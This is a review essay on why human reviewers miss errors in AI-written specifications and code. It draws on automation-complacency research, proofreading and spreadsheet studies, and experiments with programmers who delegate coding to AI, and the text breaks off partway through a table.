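*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than routine manual control, because something has usually gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice. Bainbridge distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Long-term knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback, and people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Knowledge of what the plant is doing at the moment takes time to build up, so manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before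 their shift to get a feel for it. An expert who opens an AI-written specification for the first time may have plenty of long-term knowledge but no picture yet of what this specification does.

The people who monitored early automated plants had once run them by hand, so a loss of long-term knowledge could go unnoticed. Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have those manual skills.

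Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also calls it an impossible task for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. They can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

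A proof assistant checks the proof, so the reviewer has to judge only the statement. Also, unlike a chemical reactor, a specification doesn't change while someone reads it, so a tired reviewer can return to it the next day.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how many failures operators miss.

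### Missed faults in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well 40 people watched over an automated system in a simple flight simulator. An early report of the research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults and three simultaneous tasks. The adults used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. A computer did the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any pointer that drifted.

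Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the computer missed some of them. The person had ten seconds to notice a missed fault and press a key before the fault reset itself. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For some people, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block, people with the changing computer caught significantly more of the faults it had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant computer stayed low. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last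 20 minutes, people who had used the constant computer improved but did not catch up with the others.

When the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults in each block or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form a fixed view of a computer that always behaved the same way and then stop questioning it. However, 24 people across four conditions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the level of reliability.

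Lack of knowledge can't explain these results, because both groups had detected faults well when they did the task by hand. Participants also detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, when Parasuraman and colleagues gave them only the gauges to watch. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people with a computer that warned of possible conflicts were no less alert, and no worse at detecting the conflicts it missed, than people without one.

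These findings are hard to explain by trust alone, because people who only had to watch the gauges had the same reasons to trust the computer, yet they caught its failures. People seem to miss failures only when a second task competes for their attention, and trust perhaps affects which task they neglect. A reviewer who reads one specification without other work to attend to is in a much better position to find errors than one who approves specifications while supervising several AI agents.

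Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people handed a task to the computer for ten minutes and then took it back. They did this four times and showed no lasting drop in performance.

Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer has drifted, but a reader can study a sorting specification without noticing that it doesn't cover repeated items. Taking away a reviewer's other work may therefore restore their attention, but they could still miss the error.

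### Complacency and bias among experts

Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for checking an automated system too little because it usually works. "Automation bias" means following an automated system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

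According to the review, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Hiring better reviewers may therefore not be enough, because experts can have the knowledge to recognise an error and still not use it. General warnings may also work less well than experience of a particular failure. People in the simulator knew that the computer was unreliable and still missed its failures, whereas people who had learned about one planted word in a file were better at rejecting the next one.

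Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that removing the automation can distinguish complacency and bias from lost skill. Complacency and bias disappear without the automation, but a loss of skill remains. A team could therefore have reviewers check some files without AI. Reviewers who do well on these but badly on files that an AI system has already approved probably have an attention problem.

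Good automation can be worth using even if it makes people complacent. Macnamara and colleagues cite earlier analyses which found that when people have a lot to do, they tend to do better with automation than alone if it is more than about 70% accurate. Some people kept relying on systems so inaccurate that they would have done better without them.

### Handing over more of the work

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The analysis used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a measure tended to rise as automation increased.

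| Measure | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 (not quite significant) |

The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. An AI system that writes a specification is choosing actions, whereas a tool that points out that the specification allows an empty list is doing analysis and leaves the person to decide what to write.

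These figures are weaker evidence about reviewers than they may seem. "Failure" here meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task themselves. The figures therefore measure how well people recover, not whether they would have noticed a mistake the system made while still running. Poor recovery could come from either lost awareness or rusty skills. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experimental data can predict performance in complex systems, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable.

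### When errors become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they want more evidence before reporting one. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expects a similar effect in people who review AI output, who would check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

A reviewer can behave like this for good reasons. Suppose a reviewer has the sensitivity of 2.49 used in the opening example, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The best criterion is the point at which an item is as likely to be flawed as sound. Measured in standard deviations above the average sound item, it is

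d′/2 + ln(sound items ÷ flawed items)/d′.

As flawed items become rarer, the second term grows and the reviewer should demand more evidence. For 1,000 items, this gives:

| Share of items with an error | Errors | Share caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 89% | 53 | 53 |
| 10% | 100 | 64% | 36 | 15 |
| 2% | 20 | 38% | 12 or 13 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6% | about 1 | almost none |

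Sensitivity is the same in every row, so a fall in the catch rate after a team adopts AI doesn't show that anyone has lost skill.

A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. If the share of flawed items in a set of 1,000 falls from 10% to 2%, the number of missed errors falls from 36 to about 12, because there are fewer to miss. But AI also makes it easier to produce more items. If the team has to review 5,000 items at the same rates, more than 60 errors get through.

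In formal modelling, a missed error may be much worse than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as bad, the best criterion at a 2% error rate matches the one in the table's first row. The reviewer then catches about 18 of the 20 errors but raises about 104 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

Reviewers may also underestimate how common errors are, because they see only the ones they catch. If 2% of items are flawed and a reviewer catches 38% of those, the reviewer will find a real error in fewer than 1% of items. That could make reviewers more reluctant to object, and they would then catch even fewer errors.

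In the flight simulator experiment, among people who had a computer of constant reliability, those with the more reliable one did no worse than those with the less reliable one. However, even the more reliable computer missed a fault every five minutes on average, while a person reviewing a good AI system's specifications might work for weeks without encountering a serious error.

### The price of vigilance

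Bastani and Cachon argue that keeping human supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI system becomes more accurate. In a simple example, a company pays a reviewer a fee for each item but withholds it if an error gets through. Checking an item takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and always reveals any error. A reviewer who doesn't check loses the fee only if the item has an error. To make checking worthwhile, the fee must therefore be at least $10 if one item in ten has an error, and at least $1,000 if one in a thousand does.

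Paying a bonus for each error found would be cheaper. A bonus of $1,000 per error would cost the company only $1 per item on average at the lower error rate, but reviewers might go months without earning one, and they would have a strong reason to report harmless oddities as errors. Many reviewers also care about their work for reasons other than money. But if Bainbridge is right about the limits of attention, even a very well-paid reviewer can't watch effectively for hours when almost nothing happens.

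Time can matter as much as motivation. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and these patents are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners presumably know at least as much as before, so a lack of time explains the change better than a lack of knowledge.

### Developers who start from an AI's review

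In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small programs containing seeded errors. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from a review by GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. In a third condition, the experimenters gave developers a list of every seeded error and nothing else, and told them an AI system had produced it. The analysis covered 24 reviews in each condition.

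| | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of seeded errors found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who had GPT-4's review reported more issues, but most of the extra ones were minor. They did not find more of the seeded errors, which two outside developers rated as the most serious issues on average. Most of the seeded errors made code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating it, and about a quarter to a third made a program behave wrongly. GPT-4 missed one serious bug that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

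GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded errors on average, so developers who started from them added very little. Tufano and colleagues think the AI's comments drew attention away from the rest of the code. If these developers had searched as well as those working from scratch, and had been as likely to find the errors GPT-4 missed as the ones it caught, their reviews would have included about 71% of the errors (42% plus half of the remaining 58%).

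That comparison overstates the loss, because some errors are easy for everyone to find. If GPT-4 found only errors that developers would have found anyway, the developers could have searched just as hard and still ended up at 50%. The lines they commented on are better evidence of a shift in attention. Each developer covered about as much code as before, but different developers now tended to comment on the same places. A second reviewer may therefore add less when both start from the same AI review.

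The trial was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a seeded error was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ranged from about halving those odds to about doubling them.

Neither AI condition saved developers a significant amount of time. Even those with a complete and correct list of comments had to understand each one and check it against the code, which doesn't look like blind acceptance. Their final reviews nearly always included everything on the list, but because the list was correct, this can't show whether they would have rejected a false claim.

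AI reviewers have improved much since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. A developer who only passed on such a review would now catch a large share of the bugs.

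But the agents did worse on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of a program, and up to 25.5 percentage points worse on private company code, where the necessary context is more often outside the change. If reviewers still look mainly at the code the AI flags, they will tend to miss the bugs that the AI is worst at finding. The misformalisations in long libraries of definitions could be of this kind, because a definition can look correct until someone reads the others that depend on it.

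### Following wrong advice

In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) describe a recent experiment in which clinicians became more accurate when an AI system's advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. That drop alone could come from inattention or missing knowledge. They also cite a review of research in radiology and pathology which found that wrong AI prompts can make doctors reverse correct diagnoses they had already made. These doctors had enough knowledge to reach the correct answer.

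Deferring to an AI system need not be careless. If a doctor is right 85% of the time and the system 95% of the time, a doctor who cannot tell which of them is wrong in a particular case will do better on average by following the system. The same applies to reviewers of formal models, who face more or less Bainbridge's impossible task. To improve on a system that is usually right, a reviewer needs some sign that it is wrong in the case at hand.

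People who supervise AI agents often rely on signs that are easier to check than the work itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. A reviewer could easily take a similar shortcut with Lean and skip reading the theorem statement once Lean has accepted the proof.

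## Experiments on finding errors in one's own work

There is good reason to expect people who write a specification to be worse at finding its errors than people who only read it, although the case against delegation depends on the opposite. Writers know what they meant, so they may read that instead of what they wrote, while a reviewer has only the text to go on. If this tendency is strong, a team might catch more errors after it hands the writing to an AI system, because the person checking would no longer be the author.

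### Proofreading an essay

In 1993, Daneman and Stainton tested how well students find errors in their own writing. The students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, each student proofread an essay to which the experimenters had added errors, such as "The best part of student like is socializing." Some students got their own essay. Others got another student's essay, either for the first time or after reading a correct version of it three times. All the students knew that errors had been added.

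Students who proofread their own essays found 20% fewer errors than students who proofread a familiar essay by someone else. Those with a familiar essay by someone else found 7% more errors than those with an unfamiliar one. It follows that students who proofread their own essays found about 14% fewer errors than those with an unfamiliar essay.

People should remember their own essays especially well because of the generation effect, and Daneman and Stainton think this makes errors in them harder to notice. They suggest that people who know a text extremely well read only an occasional word and fill in the rest from memory, so they don't look closely enough to see a wrong letter. If so, the disadvantage of proofreading one's own work should fade as the memory does. In a second experiment, students waited two weeks before proofreading, and then did as well on their own essays as on familiar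 essays by other people.

Moderate familiarity with a text seems to help people find errors in it. In experiments by Levy and colleagues in the 1980s, people who had already read a correct version of a passage found about 10% more typing errors than people who had not, and found them faster. The benefit extended to real words in the wrong place, such as "sale" for "sail", so these readers were not just scanning for non-words. They may have had more attention to spare because they already understood the passage.

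But these readers became familiar with a *correct* version. Someone reviewing an AI-written specification usually has only the version that may be wrong, and reading it three times could make the error feel normal. The experiments are therefore more relevant to someone who knows a correct specification and has to check an edited copy of it. They don't show that reviewers should reread a specification until they know it well.

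Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that people are worse at finding errors in their own writing. Pilotti and Chodorow (2009) had a computer replace small words, such as prepositions, with other real words, both in a passage the participant had written and in one by someone else. Their results favoured the idea that another person's errors stand out *more* in a text you know well. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) ran two eye-tracking experiments, which can directly test whether people fill in their own text from memory. People who do so should look at fewer words and move their eyes further each time. One experiment found no disadvantage for people reading their own writing, and the other found a weak one that was not statistically significant.

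A small disadvantage may still exist, especially minutes after writing, but the evidence for it is thin. That evidence also concerns only errors that the experimenters added, which no student had ever meant to write. This is closer to a person writing a specification and then checking it after an AI system has edited it. The students who failed to pick out a planted word in a list they had typed themselves were in a similar position. None of these results shows how well authors find mistakes they made themselves.

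### Looking for mistakes in a spreadsheet

Spreadsheets are closer to formal models, because each formula has an exact meaning and an error in one cell can change the final result. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet from a short description of a job. In the description, a company bids to build a wall of brick or lava rock, 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Crews of two work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour per person, plus 20% for benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot, and the company adds 30% for profit.

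The model answer has only 25 cells, and most students rated the problem as easy, but 27 of the 72 spreadsheets contained an error. Eleven students overlooked the second worker in the crew. This omission halves the cost of labour and lowers the bid for a brick wall from $1,373 to $998, which is less than the $1,056 the wall costs to build.

Most of the students then had 20 minutes of instruction on how to look for errors and got their own spreadsheets back. They didn't know whether they had made a mistake. Of the 19 students in this group with a faulty spreadsheet, 3 corrected it (16%) and 12 changed nothing. One began with two errors and ended with three.

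For comparison, Panko cites two experiments by Galletta and colleagues in which accountants and business students found about half of the errors seeded in spreadsheets. Panko suggests that people may be worse at checking their own spreadsheets than someone else's, perhaps because the thinking that led to an error also keeps them from noticing it.

The gap between 16% and about 50% is large, but the comparison is weak. Nineteen people is a very small group. Galletta's spreadsheets had a clear layout, whereas the students often crammed several steps into one cell. More importantly, the students' 30 errors were the ones left after any checking the students did as they worked. None was clearly a typing mistake or a reference to the wrong cell, perhaps because the students had already corrected those. Seventeen were omissions and 13 were errors of logic, both of which are hard for anyone to find.

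Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, brings together detection rates from several fields, which show how much the kind of error matters:

| Task | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, where the misspelling is not a word | Close to 90% |
| Proofreading, where the misspelling is another real word | About 70% |
| Finding logical errors in mathematics | About half |
| Finding omissions | Much lower than half |
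| One person checking a spreadsheet cell by cell | About half |
| A team of programmers checking code line by line | About 80% |

Even experienced spreadsheet developers working alone found only about half of the errors. The rate seems to be similar for errors that experimenters didn't plant. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers marked 54% of the naturally occurring errors in two texts and wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the words.

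A fair test would give the same faulty spreadsheets to the people who built them and to others. Studies of software inspection come close but rarely separate authors from other reviewers. A typical inspection team includes both, so the figure of about 80% for teams doesn't show which errors the author found.

In another spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. The groups found nothing new when they met, so the improvement came entirely from combining their members' lists. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three lists together would contain 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall means that people who work separately still tend to miss the same errors. A second reviewer is therefore useful, but may miss some of the same errors as the author.

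### Authors who expect to find nothing

Panko's students may have failed to correct their errors because they could not see them or because they were reluctant to change anything. No student with a correct spreadsheet changed it, which suggests that the students needed strong evidence of an error before making a change.

Authors may be strict because they think errors are unlikely. In an experiment that Panko describes, people who had just built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that it contained an error, but 86% of the spreadsheets contained one. When the experimenters later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) calls people's lack of awareness of most of their own errors "error blindness", and adds that they also overestimate their ability to find them.

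The formula for the best criterion shows how much this belief could matter. Suppose each spreadsheet counts as one item and its author has a sensitivity of 2.49, as in the earlier examples. An author who correctly believed that 86% of spreadsheets were faulty would set a low criterion and catch 98% of the faulty ones. An equally able author who put the figure at 10% would catch 64%. Panko's students did far worse than that, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain their results unless their sensitivity was also much lower than 2.49.

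A reviewer with no stake in the work may find it easier to believe that it contains mistakes. This advantage is uncertain for AI-written work, because a reviewer who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times might be as confident in it as the students were in themselves.

### Slips and misconceptions

Whether authors or outsiders are better placed to find an error depends on whether it is a slip or a misconception. A slip is a departure from what the author intended, whereas a misconception is an error in the intention itself, which the text expresses accurately.

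Suppose someone writing the sorting specification means to require that the output be a permutation of the input, but makes a slip and writes the weaker condition that every item in each list must occur in the other. An author who remembers that repeated items matter can check the formula against that requirement, whereas a reviewer who has never thought about repeated items may find the formula reasonable.

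Now suppose the author believes that the two lists only need to have the same *distinct* items. The same formula then expresses the author's intention accurately, so strictly speaking it isn't a misformalisation. Rereading it against that intention won't reveal the error, even if the author remembers every decision perfectly. To find the error, somebody has to compare the formula with what the program's users need.

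Neither the text alone nor Panko's categories show which kind of error the text contains. A student who left out the second worker may have read "crews of two" and then forgotten it, which would be a slip, or may never have registered the phrase. In the second case, the student pictured a job with one worker, so checking the spreadsheet against that picture would not reveal the error.

An independent reviewer is better placed to find a misconception because they may not share it. Of Panko's 72 students, 61 included the second worker, so a randomly chosen classmate working from the original description would have had about an 85% chance of including it. A classmate who did so might still have missed the omission in someone else's spreadsheet, but would have had a correct understanding to check it against.

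The advantage also depends on the misconception. If a requirement is so ambiguous that nine in ten readers misunderstand it in the same way, a second reader will probably misunderstand it too.

The proofreading experiments tested only slips, or changes that resemble them, so they can't show whether authors are worse than outsiders at finding misconceptions. Panko's experiment probably included both kinds of error, but no outsiders checked the same spreadsheets. The argument that outsiders are better at finding misconceptions rests mostly on logic. I find it convincing, but none of these studies measured the size of the advantage.

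### When the reviewer relies on the AI's explanation

Delegation splits the author's role between the person and the AI system. The person who asks for a specification knows roughly what they want, so they can notice when the result departs from it. But they may never have made the smaller decisions, such as whether repeated items matter, and then they have no intention to check the text against. If the request contains a misconception, the AI system may build it into the specification, and the same person will then review the result while still holding that misconception.

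A reviewer who didn't write the request is more independent but can easily lose that independence, because AI systems often explain what they have written, and reading the explanation is faster than working through the original requirement. The explanation can help the reviewer find slips. For example, if the AI writes that repeated items are preserved but the formula doesn't ensure it, the reviewer can see the mismatch.

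If the AI has misunderstood the requirement, however, its explanation and formula will probably contain the same mistake. The reviewer may treat their agreement as confirmation, but it is weak evidence that the specification is right, because both came from the same reading of the problem. A reviewer who learns the problem from that explanation also picks up the misconception, and is then in much the same position as an author checking their own work.

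The wall problem illustrates how much could be lost. Suppose 85% of reviewers would understand it correctly on their own, and half of those would then notice that a spreadsheet leaves out the second worker. Reviewers would catch the omission about 42% of the time. Now suppose they first read an explanation that describes one worker, and 60% of those who would have understood the problem accept it. The catch rate would fall to 17%. The 60% is an assumption, but any such acceptance lowers the catch rate, however carefully reviewers check the cells.

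Some evidence suggests that people can learn to judge AI-written work well if they do the judging themselves. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned students in China to write four reports in different ways. In one group, an AI system wrote each draft and the student evaluated and revised it. Another group wrote the reports without AI. At the end, 639 students checked the same AI-written report, without help, for 12 planted errors, such as invented citations and conclusions that contradicted the data. An error counted as found only if the student explained what was wrong.

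Students who had practised on AI drafts found 61% of the errors when reviewing an AI's work, compared with 51% for students who had written and checked all their own reports. The difference may be smaller for other kinds of work or after a longer gap, because the test closely resembled the first group's practice and came straight after the last report.

The students who evaluated AI drafts could consult the AI while they worked. Fan and Chang found from the logs that students who tended to depend more on AI asked it more often to do the evaluation for them. In those cases, part of the judgement in the student's review came from the system that had written the draft. Students' satisfaction with their work had almost no relation to how many errors they found, so they would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

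## Experiments with programmers who write code or have AI write it

Programs resemble formal models more closely than essays or spreadsheets do, because they follow exact rules throughout and one wrong symbol can change what they do. Several research teams have compared people who write code themselves with people who have AI write it, then tested what each group knew.

Software researchers often call the possible harm "cognitive debt". Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 for teams that save time by releasing immature code but work more slowly later as a result. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between a person's or team's understanding of software and the understanding their current or future work requires. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term for a team's loss of shared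 understanding of a system, and other researchers use it for a decline in a person's own thinking skills. The term can therefore describe a reviewer who knows little about one file or one who has lost general skill.

### Errors in a method that people wrote, prompted for or never saw

Oertel and colleagues came closest to testing whether people who delegate miss more errors. They analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers who could program in Java. Each person had three small tasks, each requiring one method (a named piece of code that does a single job). Participants wrote one method themselves, produced another with an AI chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third.

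One method had to remove the line break at the end of a text, one had to turn a percentage into a grade, and one had to calculate an invoice. The experimenters varied which task went with which condition. They told people the condition only after they had read the description, so that nobody would read less carefully because they expected help. (By the third task, people could work it out.)

Both finished methods had to pass a set of tests. An experimenter then put four errors into each method and five into a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. The errors included a number that was off by one, a reversed condition and a plus sign in place of a minus. Participants saw each faulty method beside the description of what it should do and marked whatever they thought was wrong. They could not run the code or look anything up.

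| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| False alarms, all 35 people together | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, from a statistical model | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |

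The statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks, estimates that the time per error was 22% lower for people's own code than for code they had produced with AI. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 1% to 38%. The significance test was for time per error, not for the share of errors found. People missed 16 of the 140 errors in their own code and 28 of the 140 in their AI-produced code, or about one extra error for every three people.

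People most likely did better on their own code because they knew it better than the code they had produced with AI. A greater willingness to report errors can't explain the difference, because they raised about as many false alarms on both. Skimming is also an unlikely explanation, because they spent longer on the code they had produced with AI.

### How much of the advantage was memory

After the search, the experimenters asked people whether they had found each error by remembering the original code. If the shares in the table apply to the totals, people found about 74 errors through memory in their own code and about 38 in the code produced with AI. Excluding those errors, they found about 76% of the errors in their own code and 72% in the code produced with AI. This calculation is rough and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that memory of the original code explains most of the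 gap.

The original code had passed every test, so someone who remembers writing "less than" can spot "less than or equal to" as an error without working out which of them the task requires. A person who reviews an AI system's first draft has no earlier version to remember, so this experiment, like the proofreading experiments, applies more directly to authors who check an AI system's edits to their own work.

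The experiment also left out the errors that authors are probably worst at finding. The planted errors resembled slips, and none was a missing requirement like the one that would rule out an empty list in the sorting specification. A misconception about the task would usually have made a method fail the tests, after which the experimenters showed the person an example of the failure and asked for a correction. People had therefore normally corrected their misconceptions before the search began. The 8.5-point gap thus probably overstates how much better authors would be at finding errors in a formal model they had written.

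Other features of the experiment could have made the gap smaller than it would be at work. The methods were short, and three participants who noticed little or no difference in their understanding expected one to appear in larger tasks. The chatbot was also weak by current standards, since it used Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for the researchers to run themselves, with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. Participants often had to work out what was wrong, whereas people who get a correct answer immediately have less reason to read it. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could also narrow the gap, because its code might be closer to what developers expect and so easier to understand.

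People did much worse on the three tasks with code they had not seen, two of which had solutions written by AI. This resembles reviewing AI-written work that a colleague requested. Such a reviewer has no misconceptions from writing the request, which could be an advantage, but the experiment could not detect it. The experiment does show that people learn a good deal about code by asking for it, judging it and fitting it into a program.

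### Ten minutes saved and no extra checking

People took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a method themselves and 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce one with AI. They later spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors in the AI-assisted code, but delegation still saved more than nine minutes overall, so it was clearly worthwhile in terms of time alone.

The screen recordings show no obvious difference in how people checked the two methods, for example by running the program or its tests, even though they could have used some of those ten minutes to check the code before handing it in. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done."

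Many people didn't notice that they understood one method less well. Before searching for errors, 33 of them rated their understanding of both methods. Eighteen gave the two the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher. The ratings had some value, since people who gave higher ones tended to need less time per error. When the interviewers revealed the purpose of the experiment and then asked about generated code in general, everyone agreed that they understood it less well than code they had written.

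People who kept more of the chatbot's lines or copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. The researchers had not planned this analysis. People also chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may have arisen because weaker or less interested programmers copied more.

### Students who built a website with an agent

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot, because it edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent and could accept or reject its changes. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt those examples.

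The comparison is therefore between a lot of AI help and a little. Balepur and colleagues chose this design partly because people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. Neither group of students knew that a test would follow.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts from it. An AI model had written the questions for each student's program.

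| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this extract do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the second question, the students with the agent did little better at recognising their own code than the 50% that guessing would give. This is weak evidence about reviewing, because a reviewer can usually open the file. The last two questions are more relevant because students saw the code and had to reason about it. The agent group was clearly worse at saying what an extract was for, but almost exactly as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people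 how a website behaves.

The length of the programs might explain some of the difference. The agent group's main file averaged 125 lines and the chatbot group's 83, so the students with the agent had more to remember. Within the agent group, longer files went with lower scores. However, the completeness of a student's game had little relation to their score, so the chatbot group probably did not do better just because unfinished games led to easier questions.

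### Extending the program afterwards

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a win for occupying all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. All of them could now use only the restricted chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with a better program and lost about 20 from understanding it less well, and they think these two effects cancelled out. When they adjusted for how well students had done on the original game, the difference between the groups reversed, and the chatbot group did better.

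That adjustment may be unfair to the agent group. Nearly all the students with an agent did well on the original game, whatever their ability, but in the chatbot group the better programmers did better. Comparing students with equally good games therefore tends to set strong programmers from the chatbot group against a mixture from the agent group. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for a background quiz, but it had only 12 questions and can't have removed all the differences in ability. It is safer to rely on the unadjusted result, in which students extended an agent's program about as well as others extended programs they had mostly written.

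Students who reviewed more carefully tended to understand more. The seven who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on the background quiz. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%.

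### Developers who learned a new library

A person can know one program well without learning anything that helps with the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what developers learn for later use. The 52 participants all had more than a year's experience with the programming language Python, but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and supply a complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search.

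Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time.

The AI group benefited little from using AI. Its members were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They all finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI did not. Some people in the AI group spent as much as 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot.

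The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median person with AI. Fixing some of these errors requires understanding how Trio works. Five participants in the Java experiment similarly said that their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look for planted errors. If they are right, people may learn more about finding errors by writing a specification that fails a few times than by writing one that works immediately, and reviewers who receive only finished work don't experience those failures.

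Nine developers pasted the chatbot's code and nine retyped it by hand, and the two groups had similar quiz scores. Memory experiments also suggest that retyping makes little difference, because people benefit from producing an answer themselves, which copying doesn't require.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

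| What developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
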